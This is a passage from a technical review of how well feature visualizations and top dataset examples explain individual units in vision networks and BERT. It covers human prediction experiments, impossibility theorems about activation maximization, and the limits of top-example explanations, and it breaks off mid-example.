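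Researchers had claimed that the advantage of feature visualization is that it shows people what causes a unit to fire. The photograph test doesn't establish whether people have learned this, so in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict the effect of an edit. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. If the unit responds to dog heads, for example, covering the head should reduce the activation much more than covering the lawn.

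The patches were 90 pixels wide, 40 per cent of the width of the photograph, and had the average colour of the pixels they covered. A computer tried every position and kept the two that left the activation lowest and highest. Both query images come from the same photograph, so the participant has to know which part of it matters and can't rely on knowing that a unit fires for photographs of clocks.

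The researchers recruited 323 crowdworkers, who together with two experts completed more than 12,000 trials. They tested 18 units, two from each of nine InceptionV1 layers. Participants had to get a block of practice trials entirely right before starting, and the main experiment included some easy trials to catch people who weren't paying attention. Each participant saw one of five sets of references, and the analysis used 50 crowdworkers for each set:

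- Synthetic: nine feature visualizations, made with a diversity term.
- Natural: nine of the photographs that activated the unit most strongly.
- Mixed: five such photographs and four visualizations.
- Blurred: nine photographs, blurred except for the patch most important to the unit.
- None: only the two query images.

The table compares the results with those of the first photograph experiment, in which participants also saw nine images with low activations.

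| References | Correct choice between two photographs | Correct choice between two occlusions |
|---|---|---|
| None | Close to 50% | 60 ± 3% |
| Synthetic | 82 ± 4% | 67 ± 4% |
| Natural | 92 ± 2% | 66–67% |
| Mixed | Not tested | 66–67% |
| Blurred | Not tested | 66–67% |

The abstract gives 68 per cent for synthetic images, but the table uses the figure from the results section, which reports the analysis in detail. The difference is well within the margin of error. Only the group without reference images differed significantly from the others, so every kind of image helped a little, with no clear difference between kinds.

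Even this small benefit looks less impressive next to some simple rules that need no reference images. A patch over a low-contrast area, such as blue sky, probably won't affect a unit much, and always choosing the copy whose patch covered the area with less contrast gave the right answer in 63 per cent of trials. Choosing the copy that left the main object as visible as possible did equally well. Participants with reference images did only about four percentage points better than either rule.

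The evidence suggests that inattentive crowdworkers don't explain the low scores. The two first authors, who had designed the task, took the whole test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers. Crowdworkers also used photographs well in the easier photograph test, which the researchers repeated online. The 260 participants chose correctly 84 ± 3 per cent of the time with natural references and 65 ± 3 per cent with synthetic ones.

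The photographs' 19-point lead in that repeat disappeared in the occlusion test. A likely reason is that a general resemblance in colour, texture or type of scene, which photographs convey well, helps people in the photograph test. In the occlusion test, the two query images share nearly all of these qualities.

Difficulty varied greatly between units. Participants did very well on one unit in mixed5a that seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern, and worse than chance on one in mixed3b. They also tended to do better when the two patches had very different effects on the activation. In some trials the difference was small even though the computer had looked for the most extreme positions, so part of the reason for the low average is that there was little to predict in those trials.

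### What happened when people saw both kinds of image

The mixed condition matters most for the Circuits argument, because that argument relies on combining visualizations with photographs. The researchers expected the combination to have the advantages of both, since visualizations might isolate the relevant feature and photographs are easier to understand. But participants who saw both did about as well as those who saw only one kind. The paper gives a single range, 66 to 67 per cent, for the natural, mixed and blurred conditions.

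The experts' results make this more convincing. They went through the same query images several times, first without references, then with synthetic and natural references, and finally with the mixed set. By then they had seen both kinds of image for every unit, which should have given the mixed condition an advantage. They still performed about as well as the crowdworkers.

The researchers kept the total at nine images, however, so the visualizations replaced some of the photographs. The experiment therefore tested whether four visualizations help more than four additional photographs, not whether adding visualizations to a full set of photographs helps. The margins of error are also several points wide, so the mixed set could have a benefit too small to detect. A large benefit confined to a few units is less likely, because the five conditions gave fairly similar results for most units.

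Olah and colleagues argued that agreement between a unit's photographs and its visualizations is strong evidence. Testing this would require separating the units whose photographs and visualizations suggest the same thing from those where they suggest different things, then comparing how well people predict each group. The mixed condition averages over both groups. Its results give good reason to doubt that seeing both kinds of image makes people much better at predicting the effect of an edit, but they leave open whether predictions are more reliable when the images agree.

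Zimmermann and colleagues also checked how often participants gave the same answers. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. The highest average value was 0.40. People who had seen unaltered photographs, alone or in the mixed set, agreed with one another more than those who had seen only visualizations. The researchers suggested that people are more used to photographs and so pick up the same information from them more consistently.

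### Larger and newer networks

All of these results came from InceptionV1. Larger networks might be easier to interpret, because a network with more units has less need to store several features in each one. Networks trained on more data also classify images more like people do. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this by applying the photograph test to nine networks. They ranged from InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images from the web.

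The researchers drew 84 units at random from each network and collected answers from 30 people per unit. They gathered more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. With natural references, people chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every network. Larger networks and more training data did not improve the score. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of ten points would matter in practice, and they found no such improvement over InceptionV1. The newer designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer (ViT), did slightly worse. So InceptionV1 is, if anything, a favorable network for testing these methods.

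Photographs were more helpful than feature visualizations in every network where the researchers compared the two. The researchers left the vision transformers out of this comparison because they didn't think there was a sound way to produce visualizations for them. One network had been trained to resist adversarial examples, which should reduce the noise that spoils visualizations. Its visualizations were more helpful than the ordinary version's, but photographs were still far better.

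The units that people predicted well from photographs were often different from those they predicted well from visualizations, which fits the earlier finding that a unit can be hard with one kind of image and easy with the other. Scores for the two kinds of image were moderately correlated in a few networks, but there was no general pattern.

The most worrying result came from using less extreme query images. The researchers had originally taken these from the very ends of a unit's activation range. They repeated the test on two networks with query images from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, and later from the 95th and 85th. Even at the 99th percentile, accuracy fell sharply with photographs and almost to chance with visualizations. The units that were easiest in the original test did not necessarily remain easy. An image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more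 than 99 per cent of images do, so the high scores in the original test apply to a very small part of the unit's behavior.

The harder test may have been unfair, because a unit might respond to one thing at the top of its range and to something else lower down. The researchers looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found only one, which tapered off smoothly. They took this to mean that the query images still came from the same kind of behavior. That conclusion seems premature, because the activations from two triggers can overlap and produce a smooth distribution. The two query images are also closer together in activation in the harder test, so even someone who understands the unit has a smaller difference to judge by.

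Participants in the harder test still saw references only from the extremes, whereas the curve detector researchers had looked at images from the whole range. It isn't clear how much smaller the drop would be if participants also saw references from the middle.

### A newer way of making visualizations

Poor visualizations might also explain some of these results. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that the 2017 recipe works badly on large modern networks. On a vision transformer, it produced images with much more fine detail than photographs have. Their method, MACO, prevents this by treating an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude r, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which determines where its crests fall. MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average in natural photographs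 and searches only over the phases:

φ* = argmax a(F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ)))

Here F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image. Like the older recipe, the method applies random transformations, but it needs only cropping and a little added noise. The researchers adjust the phases because people rely mainly on phase to recognize objects. MACO can also add a mask that fades out the parts of the image that mattered least during the search.

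Of the 191 people recruited for an occlusion test, 174 were included in the analysis. Participants saw visualizations from the 2017 recipe, MACO images with the mask, MACO images without it, or no reference images. Each person completed 57 trials, covering 19 object classes in each of three networks.

Compared with having no references, MACO images multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5 without the mask and by about 2 with it. Someone who would be right 60 per cent of the time without references would be right about 79 per cent of the time if their odds were multiplied by 2.5. Visualizations from the 2017 recipe made no significant difference. These results are the best evidence in these experiments that a better visualization method can help people predict the effect of an edit.

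The MACO study had no group that saw photographs as references, so it doesn't show whether MACO would beat the references that worked best in the photograph tests. The units also came from the output layer, where each one stands for a class such as "broccoli" or "cowboy boot", so participants mainly had to recognize the object in the visualization and find it in the photograph. That is probably much easier than working out what an unnamed unit in the middle of a network responds to.

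The researchers also excluded 17 people who scored significantly below chance. Some may have misunderstood the instructions, but a misleading visualization could also cause someone to score below chance. Excluding people for that reason would make the visualizations look better than they are. The paper gives no breakdown that would separate these explanations.

A pilot study with 42 people shows how much the result depends on where the patches go. Fel and colleagues first placed them as in the 2021 experiment. The patch that left the activation highest often landed on the background, and participants without references were right 83 per cent of the time. For the main study, the researchers moved that patch onto another object or another part of the same object.

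They also warned that more realistic images don't necessarily explain a network better. A visualization may have to look unnatural to show that a network relies on something odd. In their tests on another vision transformer, removing the random crops and noise more than doubled the activation but made the images less like photographs. VITAL, the 2025 method that matches the activations of real images, goes further towards realism, so it has the same problem.

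### Measuring a unit without asking people

Human experiments are too expensive to cover a whole network. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They released the responses, query images and reference images for 767 units as a dataset called ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability, so that others could develop a program that estimates how well people would predict a unit. Such a program would rate the unit itself, unlike automated methods that score a written description of what the unit does.

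The researchers thought a unit might be easier to predict if its activation was concentrated in one part of the image, because people could see what it was responding to, or if it fired rarely, because it might respond to something more specific. Neither property reliably predicted how well people did. A unit's position in the network was also a weak predictor, except in the two networks trained on the 400 million web images, where people found units in later layers easier.

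Besides saving money with an automatic measure of interpretability, researchers could eventually train networks to score well on it. Zimmermann and colleagues hoped for this, since they had found that interpretability doesn't improve by itself as networks grow. But a measure fitted to the original photograph test would share that test's focus on extreme activations. Training on it could produce units that are easy to predict at the ends of their range but as confusing as before elsewhere. It would be better to fit the measure to people's answers on the harder versions of the test.

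### How much the experiments say about expert analysis

Covering part of a photograph with a square creates an image unlike those the network trained on. To check whether this disrupted the network, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) compared its five most likely classes before and after the covering, and found that they overlapped for 97.8 per cent of the images. This is reassuring about the network as a whole, but the square's straight edges and corners could still affect individual units, such as an edge detector in an early layer, without changing the final classification. A square of fixed size also can't remove a texture that covers the whole photograph, so for some units neither patch removes the cause of the activation.

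It is unclear whether participants' poor predictions count against the conclusions of trained analysts. Participants in the occlusion test took about four to nine seconds per trial and had at most nine reference images. The curve detector researchers spent months on one family of units, drew their own test images and read the weights. Experts' small advantage in these experiments therefore shows only that experience adds little when the expert has the same few images and can't investigate further. The experiments also used mostly random units, while the curve detector researchers had picked a family that was relatively easy to check.

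The results are more relevant to the claim that a quick look at visualizations and dataset examples usually reveals a unit's main function. Participants had only a quick look, and with photographs they could usually tell which of two extreme images activated the unit more. But they did much worse with slightly less extreme images, and only a little better than simple rules at identifying which part of an image mattered. A quick look may still suggest a good hypothesis about a unit, but for most units these experiments give little reason to trust that hypothesis before testing it on ordinary inputs.

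## What a maximizing image can and cannot reveal

In the human experiments, accuracy fell sharply when the query images did not come from the ends of a unit's activation range. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical reason to expect this. A feature visualization shows where a unit's activation peaks, and we can infer very little about a function's values elsewhere from where it peaks.

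### Two units with the same best input

Geirhos and colleagues asked whether someone who has seen a unit's visualization can predict the unit's activation on a new input. This gave them a way to test whether visualizations help researchers understand a unit, as researchers often say they do. Without such a test, the claim is too vague to prove or disprove.

Suppose the input is a single number x between 0 and 1, such as the brightness of one pixel, and two units compute these functions:

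f(x) = 0.02x for x up to 0.5, then 1.98x − 0.98

g(x) = 1.98x for x up to 0.5, then 0.02x + 0.98

Both units' activations rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, so searching for the most and least activating inputs returns x = 1 and x = 0 for either unit. But at x = 0.5 the first unit's activation is 0.01 and the second's is 0.99. The first barely responds to anything but bright pixels, while the second responds almost fully to medium ones. Someone who has seen only the two extremes can't tell which unit they have. The safest guess at x = 0.5 is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.49 in both cases.

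These functions are also easy for a network to compute. For example, f(x) = 0.02 ReLU(x) + 1.96 ReLU(x − 0.5) takes just two hidden units.

### The theorems

In the general version, the researcher has more information than a real visualization would provide. They know four exact facts about a function f, together written Φ(f): the inputs with the lowest and highest activations, and those two activations, f_min and f_max. A real search finds a strongly activating image but can't guarantee that it has the highest activation. The researcher uses some rule D to turn Φ(f) into a prediction D(x) for every input x. The rule can be anything, including a person's judgement.

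Proposition 1 states that there is a rule whose error never exceeds half the unit's range:

|f(x) − D(x)| ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2 for every x

This rule always guesses the value halfway between the minimum and the maximum. It takes no notice of what the images look like.

Theorem 1 states that no rule can guarantee anything better. For any rule D and any function f of the types it covers, there is another function f′ of the same type with Φ(f′) = Φ(f) and

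|f′(x) − D(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min)/2 for at least one x

The proof uses a pair of functions like f and g. Because they share the same four facts, any rule makes the same prediction for both. At the midpoint one function is at its minimum and the other at its maximum, so the prediction must miss at least one of them by half the range or more. (The functions in the proof have flat stretches, which is how they reach the full range. The slopes of 0.02 in the example avoid ties for the highest and lowest input.)

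Theorem 2 covers the easier task of predicting only whether the activation on a new input is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Even this is impossible to guarantee for most types of function. In the table, "no" means there is no guarantee, although a prediction may still be right.

| What the researcher knows about the function | Can they predict its value, even approximately? | Can they tell whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
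|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a neural network trained to minimize its average error | No | No |
| It consists of straight pieces (piecewise affine) | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls (monotonic) | No | No |
| It is bowl-shaped (convex) | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit L (Lipschitz) | No | Only if L is small |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant (affine) | No | No |
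| It is a straight line in one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The last two cases are simple because two points determine a straight line and one point determines a constant. The Lipschitz case is a partial exception. Suppose again that a function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. If L = 1, the function must be a straight line. If L = 1.2, its value at x = 0.5 must be between 0.4 and 0.6, and any input above about 0.58 must give a value closer to 1 than to 0. Once L reaches 2, the value at x = 0.5 can be anything from 0 to 1. Image networks are unlikely to have such gentle slopes, since tiny changes to an image can completely change their output.

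It may seem surprising that weighted sums fail, because they are so simple. Consider two units that look at two pixels, p and q:

A = 0.99p + 0.01(1 − q)

B = 0.01p + 0.99(1 − q)

Units A and B both respond most when pixel p is white (1) and pixel q is black (0), and least when the colours are reversed. But when both pixels are white, A's activation is 0.99 and B's is 0.01. The maximizing image is the same for both units, so it doesn't show which pixel matters to each. Dataset examples have the same problem, as in the case of the bird on a branch.

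This failure depends on the limit on pixel values, because the search pushes both pixels to their extremes. Geirhos and colleagues note that adding a penalty to the search might prevent it. Suppose a unit computes w·x + b and the search maximizes w·x + b − λ|x|², where λ sets the penalty's strength. If no pixel reaches its limit, the best image is x = w/(2λ), a scaled copy of the weights. The right kind of visualization can therefore reveal nearly everything about a first-layer unit, whose input to the ReLU is a weighted sum of pixels. Units in later layers have no single set of pixel weights to show.

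### Adding the nine strongest natural inputs

The Circuits argument relies on dataset examples as well as visualizations, but the examples may not supply what the visualization lacks. Suppose a dataset contains 1,001 inputs spaced evenly from 0 to 1. Both f and g increase over this whole range, so their nine strongest inputs are the same, from 0.992 to 1, and looking at them doesn't help distinguish f from g.

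Recording the activations as well would let the researcher tell these two units apart, because the weakest of the nine inputs gives 0.984 for f and 0.9998 for g. But a third unit could match g on all nine inputs and then fall almost to zero by x = 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues similarly argue that their results extend to top examples, because two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still differ greatly, even near those points.

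A single example from the middle of the range would distinguish f from g. This is a reason to sample from the whole range, as the curve detector researchers did. Sampling is less conclusive for images than for a single number, because images can differ in a great many ways and the dataset covers only some of them.

When a unit's visualization matches its top nine photographs, both are evidence about what activates it most strongly, so their agreement can't rule out a different, weaker trigger. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that people who alter a network can make both its visualizations and its top examples misleading.

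### How much the worst case matters

The theorems prove that misleading units can exist, but not that training often produces them. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that their counterexamples are very simple functions, so there is no obvious reason why training would avoid them. Working out how often such units occur would require a theory of which functions training tends to produce, which is an open problem.

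The theorems also measure the largest error on any single input, including images that no camera would take. A rule could be right about nearly every photograph and still count as a failure. According to the paper, similar results hold for other measures of error, but with constants that depend on the number of input dimensions. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 dimensions, so we may learn very little from the theorems about the average error on photographs.

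People in the photograph tests did better than chance with synthetic images. Geirhos and colleagues explain that this is consistent with the theorem, because people's guesses may happen to suit the particular units they were shown. The theorem implies only that those guesses would be wrong for some other possible units with the same visualizations. The researchers know of no way to tell in advance which kind of unit a person is looking at, but further tests on a particular unit can settle much of this. Tests with drawn curves, for example, showed how the curve detectors respond to shapes very different from their preferred one.

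The theory also suggests that units that behave more linearly should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units in InceptionV1, using the human scores from the 2023 study of nine networks. They started the search from photographs that strongly activated a unit and measured how much the gradient turned from one step to the next. People did better on units whose gradient turned less at the beginning, with a rank correlation of −0.36. The correlation weakened when the researchers included all 512 steps, and a second measure of linearity showed almost no correlation (0.02). They call this preliminary evidence, but even that may overstate it, because they looked at many path lengths and some were likely to show a correlation by chance.

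### How InceptionV1 processes visualizations

Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. They reasoned that if a visualization explains how the network recognizes cats in photographs, the network should process the visualization much as it processes photographs of cats. They used units in the last layer because each one stands for a known class.

To compare two images at a given layer, the researchers ranked all the layer's activations for each image and calculated the correlation r between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. They did this for three kinds of pair:

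- two photographs of the same class, which shows how much similarity one could hope for
- photographs of different classes, which shows how similar unrelated images are
- a photograph and a visualization of the same class

They then rescaled the third result using the other two:

s = (r_visualization − r_different)/(r_same − r_different)

A score of 1 means the visualization resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. If the visualization had a correlation of 0.21 with photographs of its class, and photographs had a correlation of 0.30 within the class and 0.20 between classes, the score would be 0.1.

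The researchers estimated that the full set of comparisons would have taken about 1,800 years of computing. They chose ten classes at random, made ten visualizations for each and compared a sample of the pairs. They also left out photographs that the network had misclassified.

The score stayed around 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. The rise offers little reassurance, because the search maximizes a unit in the last layer, so the layers just before it must contain something that activates it. Geirhos and colleagues also note that similar activations in later layers don't show that the signals arrived by the same route.

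A reviewer asked whether the visualizations scored badly only because they are off-distribution, meaning unlike anything the network was trained on. The researchers recalculated the two baselines with photographs from other datasets, including one with none of the ImageNet classes. Photographs of the same class were still much more similar to each other than visualizations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. This shows that the network processes unfamiliar photographs consistently. But both photographs in each new pair came from the same unfamiliar dataset, whereas the original test compared a visualization with a familiar photograph. Comparing unfamiliar photographs of a class with ImageNet photographs of that class would have been closer to the original test.

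### Whether a visualization should resemble a photograph

The low scores are evidence against the claim that visualizations show how a network processes photographs. They are weaker evidence against the more modest claim that a visualization shows something that excites the unit.

One reason is that the measure compares activations position by position. The largest layer has 802,816 values, one for each channel at each location. Photographs usually have one main object near the centre, while visualizations often repeat parts of an object across the image. A visualization could therefore contain the right ears and fur but score badly because they are in the wrong places. It isn't clear how much of the result this explains.

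A more fundamental problem is that a visualization can do worse on the test because it leaves out irrelevant content, even though leaving it out is one of the main reasons for making visualizations. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a dataset where all the cows stand on grass. A realistic visualization of cows on grass would pass the test but suggest the wrong trigger. A picture of grass alone would describe the unit better, but the network would probably process it less like the photographs because the cow is missing. Geirhos and colleagues describe passing the test as necessary but not sufficient, though their example suggests that it may not always be necessary.

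This objection is weaker for the class units that Geirhos and colleagues tested. A visualization for "cat" ought to contain several parts of a cat, so they argue that the middle layers, which supposedly detect such parts, should respond to it as they do to photographs. They accept that the earliest layers could respond differently.

The results also don't transfer directly to units inside the network. A curve detector's visualization needs to contain only a curve, and the signal passes through far fewer layers before it reaches the unit. Researchers have no ready-made class of photographs to compare the visualization with, although they could use the unit's top examples instead.

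### Using visualizations to suggest hypotheses

In a summary for the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues still recommend feature visualization for exploring a network and generating hypotheses, but not for confirming them. In the paper, they add that researchers should always combine it with other methods, including dataset examples, and should run the similarity test on any new visualization method. The Circuits researchers also combined methods. The two groups disagree about how far a visualization and a set of top photographs can go towards confirming a hypothesis on their own.

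*Feature Accentuation* (2024) followed the advice about testing new methods. It starts the search from a photograph x₀ instead of random noise, and subtracts a penalty if the activations h in a chosen layer move too far from those of the photograph:

x* = argmax [a(x) − λ|h(x) − h(x₀)|]

Ordinary visualizations scored poorly on a version of the similarity test, as they had for Geirhos and colleagues. With a moderate penalty, the new images resembled photographs of the class even more than the photographs resembled one another, partly because the method starts from a real photograph and penalizes unnatural activations. Too strong a penalty, however, lowered the scores in later layers.

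The method also changes the question from what excites a unit in general to what excites it in one photograph, but the answer can still be misleading. When the researchers maximized the school bus unit starting from a photograph of an iguana, bus-like features appeared in the image, although the original photograph had strongly inhibited that unit. They therefore added a mask to show only the areas that had affected the unit in the original photograph.

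Geirhos and colleagues suggested that a more reliable method might have to abandon maximizing activation. In 2025, *VITAL* did this by matching the activations of real images. Its tests also add to the evidence against simple maximization. When the researchers used the 2017 approach to visualize the output classes of ResNet-50, another image classifier, the network assigned only 21 per cent of the images to the intended class, compared with 99.9 per cent of the VITAL images. Maximization can fail in this way because raising the score for one class doesn't ensure that it exceeds the scores for all the others.

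For a unit inside the network, VITAL imitates the image patches that activate the unit most. Because the method uses such dataset examples to make its picture, agreement between the picture and the examples is much weaker confirmation than it would be for an image synthesized from noise. The same problem affects one part of the user study, in which 58 participants rated how closely each visualization matched patches that strongly activated the unit. VITAL did better than MACO, the 2023 method, but VITAL is designed to produce that resemblance. The study shows that the pictures are clearer, but not that they give additional information about the unit.

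Researchers still use the older combination. In late 2025, *Probing the Probes* used activation maximization to study directions in a network's activations that stood for concepts such as "boat", "cat" and "horse". The synthetic images were sometimes hard to interpret but consistent with prototypical photographs, and the researchers took this to suggest some alignment between the directions and the concepts. Their caution is appropriate because the agreement covers only inputs that match a direction unusually well.

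### Trying activation maximization on BERT

The gap between an optimized input and a natural one is easier to measure in text than in images. Words are discrete, so a search can't adjust them slightly as it can pixels. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (Baeumel, Vijayakumar et al., 2023) gets around this in BERT, a 2018 language model, by letting the search blend words.

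BERT's input for a word is a list of 30,522 numbers, one for each entry in its vocabulary, with a 1 for the word itself and 0 for the others. The researchers let the search use any numbers, and placed the resulting "word" on its own between the markers that open and close a text. They optimized an input for each of 924 neurons, 77 from each of BERT's 12 layers, in 5,000 steps with no penalty for unnatural inputs. They also fed in every real vocabulary entry to find the one that activated each neuron most.

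| | Optimized input | Best real word |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 42.5 | 1.28 |
| Average size of the input vector | 21.8 | 16.9 |

The best real word produced only about 3 per cent of the activation the search achieved. The optimized vectors were slightly larger, but not nearly enough to explain the difference.

The optimized inputs didn't resemble words either. Baeumel and colleagues compared them with BERT's internal vectors for real words using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average similarity to the closest word was 0.12. It rose to 0.16 in the last layer, which is close to the similarity between "sofa" and "unit" (0.15) and far below that between "sofa" and "couch" (0.67). For one neuron in the last layer, the closest words were "contradictory", "cerambycidae" (a family of beetles) and "conflicting".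 Two of these suggest a meaning, but the similarities were all below 0.2. For 99.7 per cent of the neurons, the word closest to the optimized input wasn't the word that activated the neuron most.

Baeumel and colleagues concluded that individual neurons in BERT generally don't stand for words. They also optimized inputs for groups made up of the neurons that a particular word activated most. These inputs seemed to come close to real words only when the groups contained 250 to 450 neurons, which fits the idea that the model spreads a word's meaning over many neurons.

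They also argued that explanations based on real words are unlikely to be faithful, because such words produce so little of a neuron's potential activation. This argument is less convincing. BERT receives only real words in normal use, so a neuron's behavior at activations around 1 probably matters much more for predicting BERT's behavior than the inputs that could drive the neuron to 42. The comparison also used single words, while BERT normally processes whole sentences, and some neurons may respond much more strongly to a word in context. The search had no penalty for unnatural inputs, so its results are best compared with the static that an unconstrained search produces for images.

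## Dataset examples that suggest the wrong concept

The search on BERT produced inputs unlike any real word. Real sentences avoid that problem, but the sentences that activate a neuron most can still suggest the wrong concept. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, in which a neuron seems to encode one simple concept but encodes something far more complex.

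"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" collected each neuron's most strongly activating sentences separately from several text datasets and annotated the patterns in them. A neuron's top sentences from one dataset often shared a clear pattern, but its top sentences from another dataset rarely shared that same pattern. Weighted combinations of neurons had the same problem.

The researchers traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences from different datasets occupy different regions of the activation space, and sentences close together in that space tend to be similar, which they called local coherence. Suppose a neuron's activation runs from 1 to 3 on questions from a web forum and from 4 to 6 on sentences from an encyclopedia. The forum questions that activate it most lie together at one edge of their region, so they resemble one another and might all be about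 programming. The encyclopedia sentences that activate it most lie at the edge of a different region and might all be about football. But an encyclopedia sentence about neither subject may have an activation of 4, which is higher than that of any programming question.

On this account, a coherent set of top sentences is weak evidence, because almost any direction through such a space would have one. The other cause was that common text collections cover only a small part of the range of possible English sentences, so a dataset may contain no examples that reveal the mistake. Work on newer language models has the same limitation. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) acknowledges that descriptions based on top examples depend on the text collection and can miss patterns that are rare or absent there.

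### Features that always occur together

A unit's top examples show what activates it along with whatever usually appears with it, as with the clocks that activated the curve detector 3b:379. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) describes a more serious hypothetical case, a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. One of its neurons responds to markings that a particular hospital puts on its X-rays, but a researcher believes the neuron detects cloudy areas in the lungs.

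If two features always occur together, more data of the same kind won't show which one a neuron responds to. Suppose every X-ray with cloudy lungs has a particular marking and no other X-ray does. Automated methods look for the concept c whose labels c(x₁), …, c(xₙ) best match the neuron's activations f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) on a set of images. Here both concepts have the same labels, so any such method must give them the same score. Looking at weaker activations doesn't separate them either. The researcher needs a counterexample, either a clear lung with the marking or a cloudy lung without it.

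An image generator can produce counterexamples by editing photographs. *LINE* (2026) removed a volcano or a steam train from a photograph and kept the rest of the scene. The activation of the neurons labelled with those objects fell to near zero, so the surroundings alone don't activate them. However, this edit removes the volcano's outline, texture and smoke together, so we can't tell from it which of them the neuron responds to.

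### A second trigger below the top ranks

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a neuron in ResNet-50 for which the images that activate it most strongly show snow and skiing. Images that activate it less strongly mostly show dogs and similar animals. The two subjects may be related, since ImageNet has a class for dog sleds, but someone who looked only at the top images would not have thought of dogs.

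Oikarinen and Weng also measured how much these lower activations matter to the network. They set each of ResNet-50's channels to zero in turn and recorded how accuracy and loss changed on every image in the ImageNet validation set. They then added up the absolute values of these changes and calculated what share came from the images that activated the channel most.

| Images with the strongest activations | Share of all images | Share of the channel's total effect |
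|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.258% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.52% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10.2% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31.4% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77.5% |

One popular method describes a neuron using its top 15 images. These have about nine times the effect of average images on the output, but together they account for only about 0.25% of the total effect. This is good evidence that the top images leave out most of a channel's effect on the output. It is weaker evidence that the channel responds to other concepts, because the measure counts every change in the output. If a channel had nearly the same activation on every image, its effect would be spread across all of them even if it didn't respond to a second concept.

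A high rank doesn't always mean a strong response. According to *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), some top-ranked images push a neuron only slightly above its median activation, which suggests that the neuron has no clear preference.

### A trigger missing from the dataset

Suppose a unit responds to something that appears in 1 of every 100,000 images. The chance that a random set of 50,000 images contains no example is

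(1 − 1/100,000)^50,000 ≈ e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61

So about 61 per cent of such sets would contain no examples of the trigger, and no way of sorting or sampling their images could reveal it. A set of 1.2 million images, about the size of ImageNet's training set, would contain 12 examples on average and almost certainly at least one.

But a panel of the top nine shows these images only if they outrank the images of the main trigger. Suppose the main trigger appears in 1 of every 1,000 images, or 1,200 images in the large set, and that both triggers activate the unit equally strongly. The 12 rare images then fall at random in a ranking of 1,212, and the chance that at least one is in the top nine is only about 9 per cent. A second trigger can therefore stay hidden because it is rare. If it also activates the unit less strongly, it is even less likely to appear in the panel.

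Yan and colleagues worked out how the rarity of a concept limits confidence in a neuron's label. One common score, the AUC, is the probability that a random image with the concept activates the neuron more than a random image without it. A score of 0.5 means that the neuron doesn't distinguish between them, and 1 means that it always does. If a share ρ of n images contains the concept, then with probability 1 − δ the measured score is within r of the true one, where

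r = √(ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n))

With 50,000 images and 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05), the margin r is about 0.01 for a concept in half of the images. It rises to 0.19 for a concept in 50 images and 1.36 for a concept in just one. A margin of 1.36 guarantees nothing, since the score is always between 0 and 1. For rare concepts, the margin depends mainly on how many images contain the concept, so adding images without it hardly helps. The formula gives a worst-case margin for one concept, and a researcher comparing 1,000 candidate concepts needs margins about 70 per cent wider.

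Yan and colleagues also simulated a concept present in 1 of 1,000 images, with a neuron counted as active on the 5 per cent of images that activated it most. The neuron was active on 90 per cent of the images with the concept, but only 1.8 per cent of the images on which it was active contained the concept. Of the five scores the researchers compared, plain accuracy, the share of images with both an active neuron and the concept or with neither, needed the fewest images to become stable. But accuracy reveals little about a concept this rare, because most images have neither. It is 95.08 per cent for this concept and 95 per cent for one that never appears.

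### Neurons activated by absent concepts

A neuron can also respond to what an image lacks. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation:

f(input with the concept) < f(input without the concept)

They compare this to fly vision, where some neurons respond to rightward motion but are inhibited by leftward motion. To build such a neuron, a network needs both a negative weight from a unit that detects the unwanted concept and a source of excitation when that concept is missing, such as a different concept or the bias.

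Images that show what is present can hide this behavior. Take two hypothetical units, where p is how strongly an image shows a Border Collie and q is how strongly it shows another breed:

A = ReLU(2p)

B = ReLU(2p − 3q)

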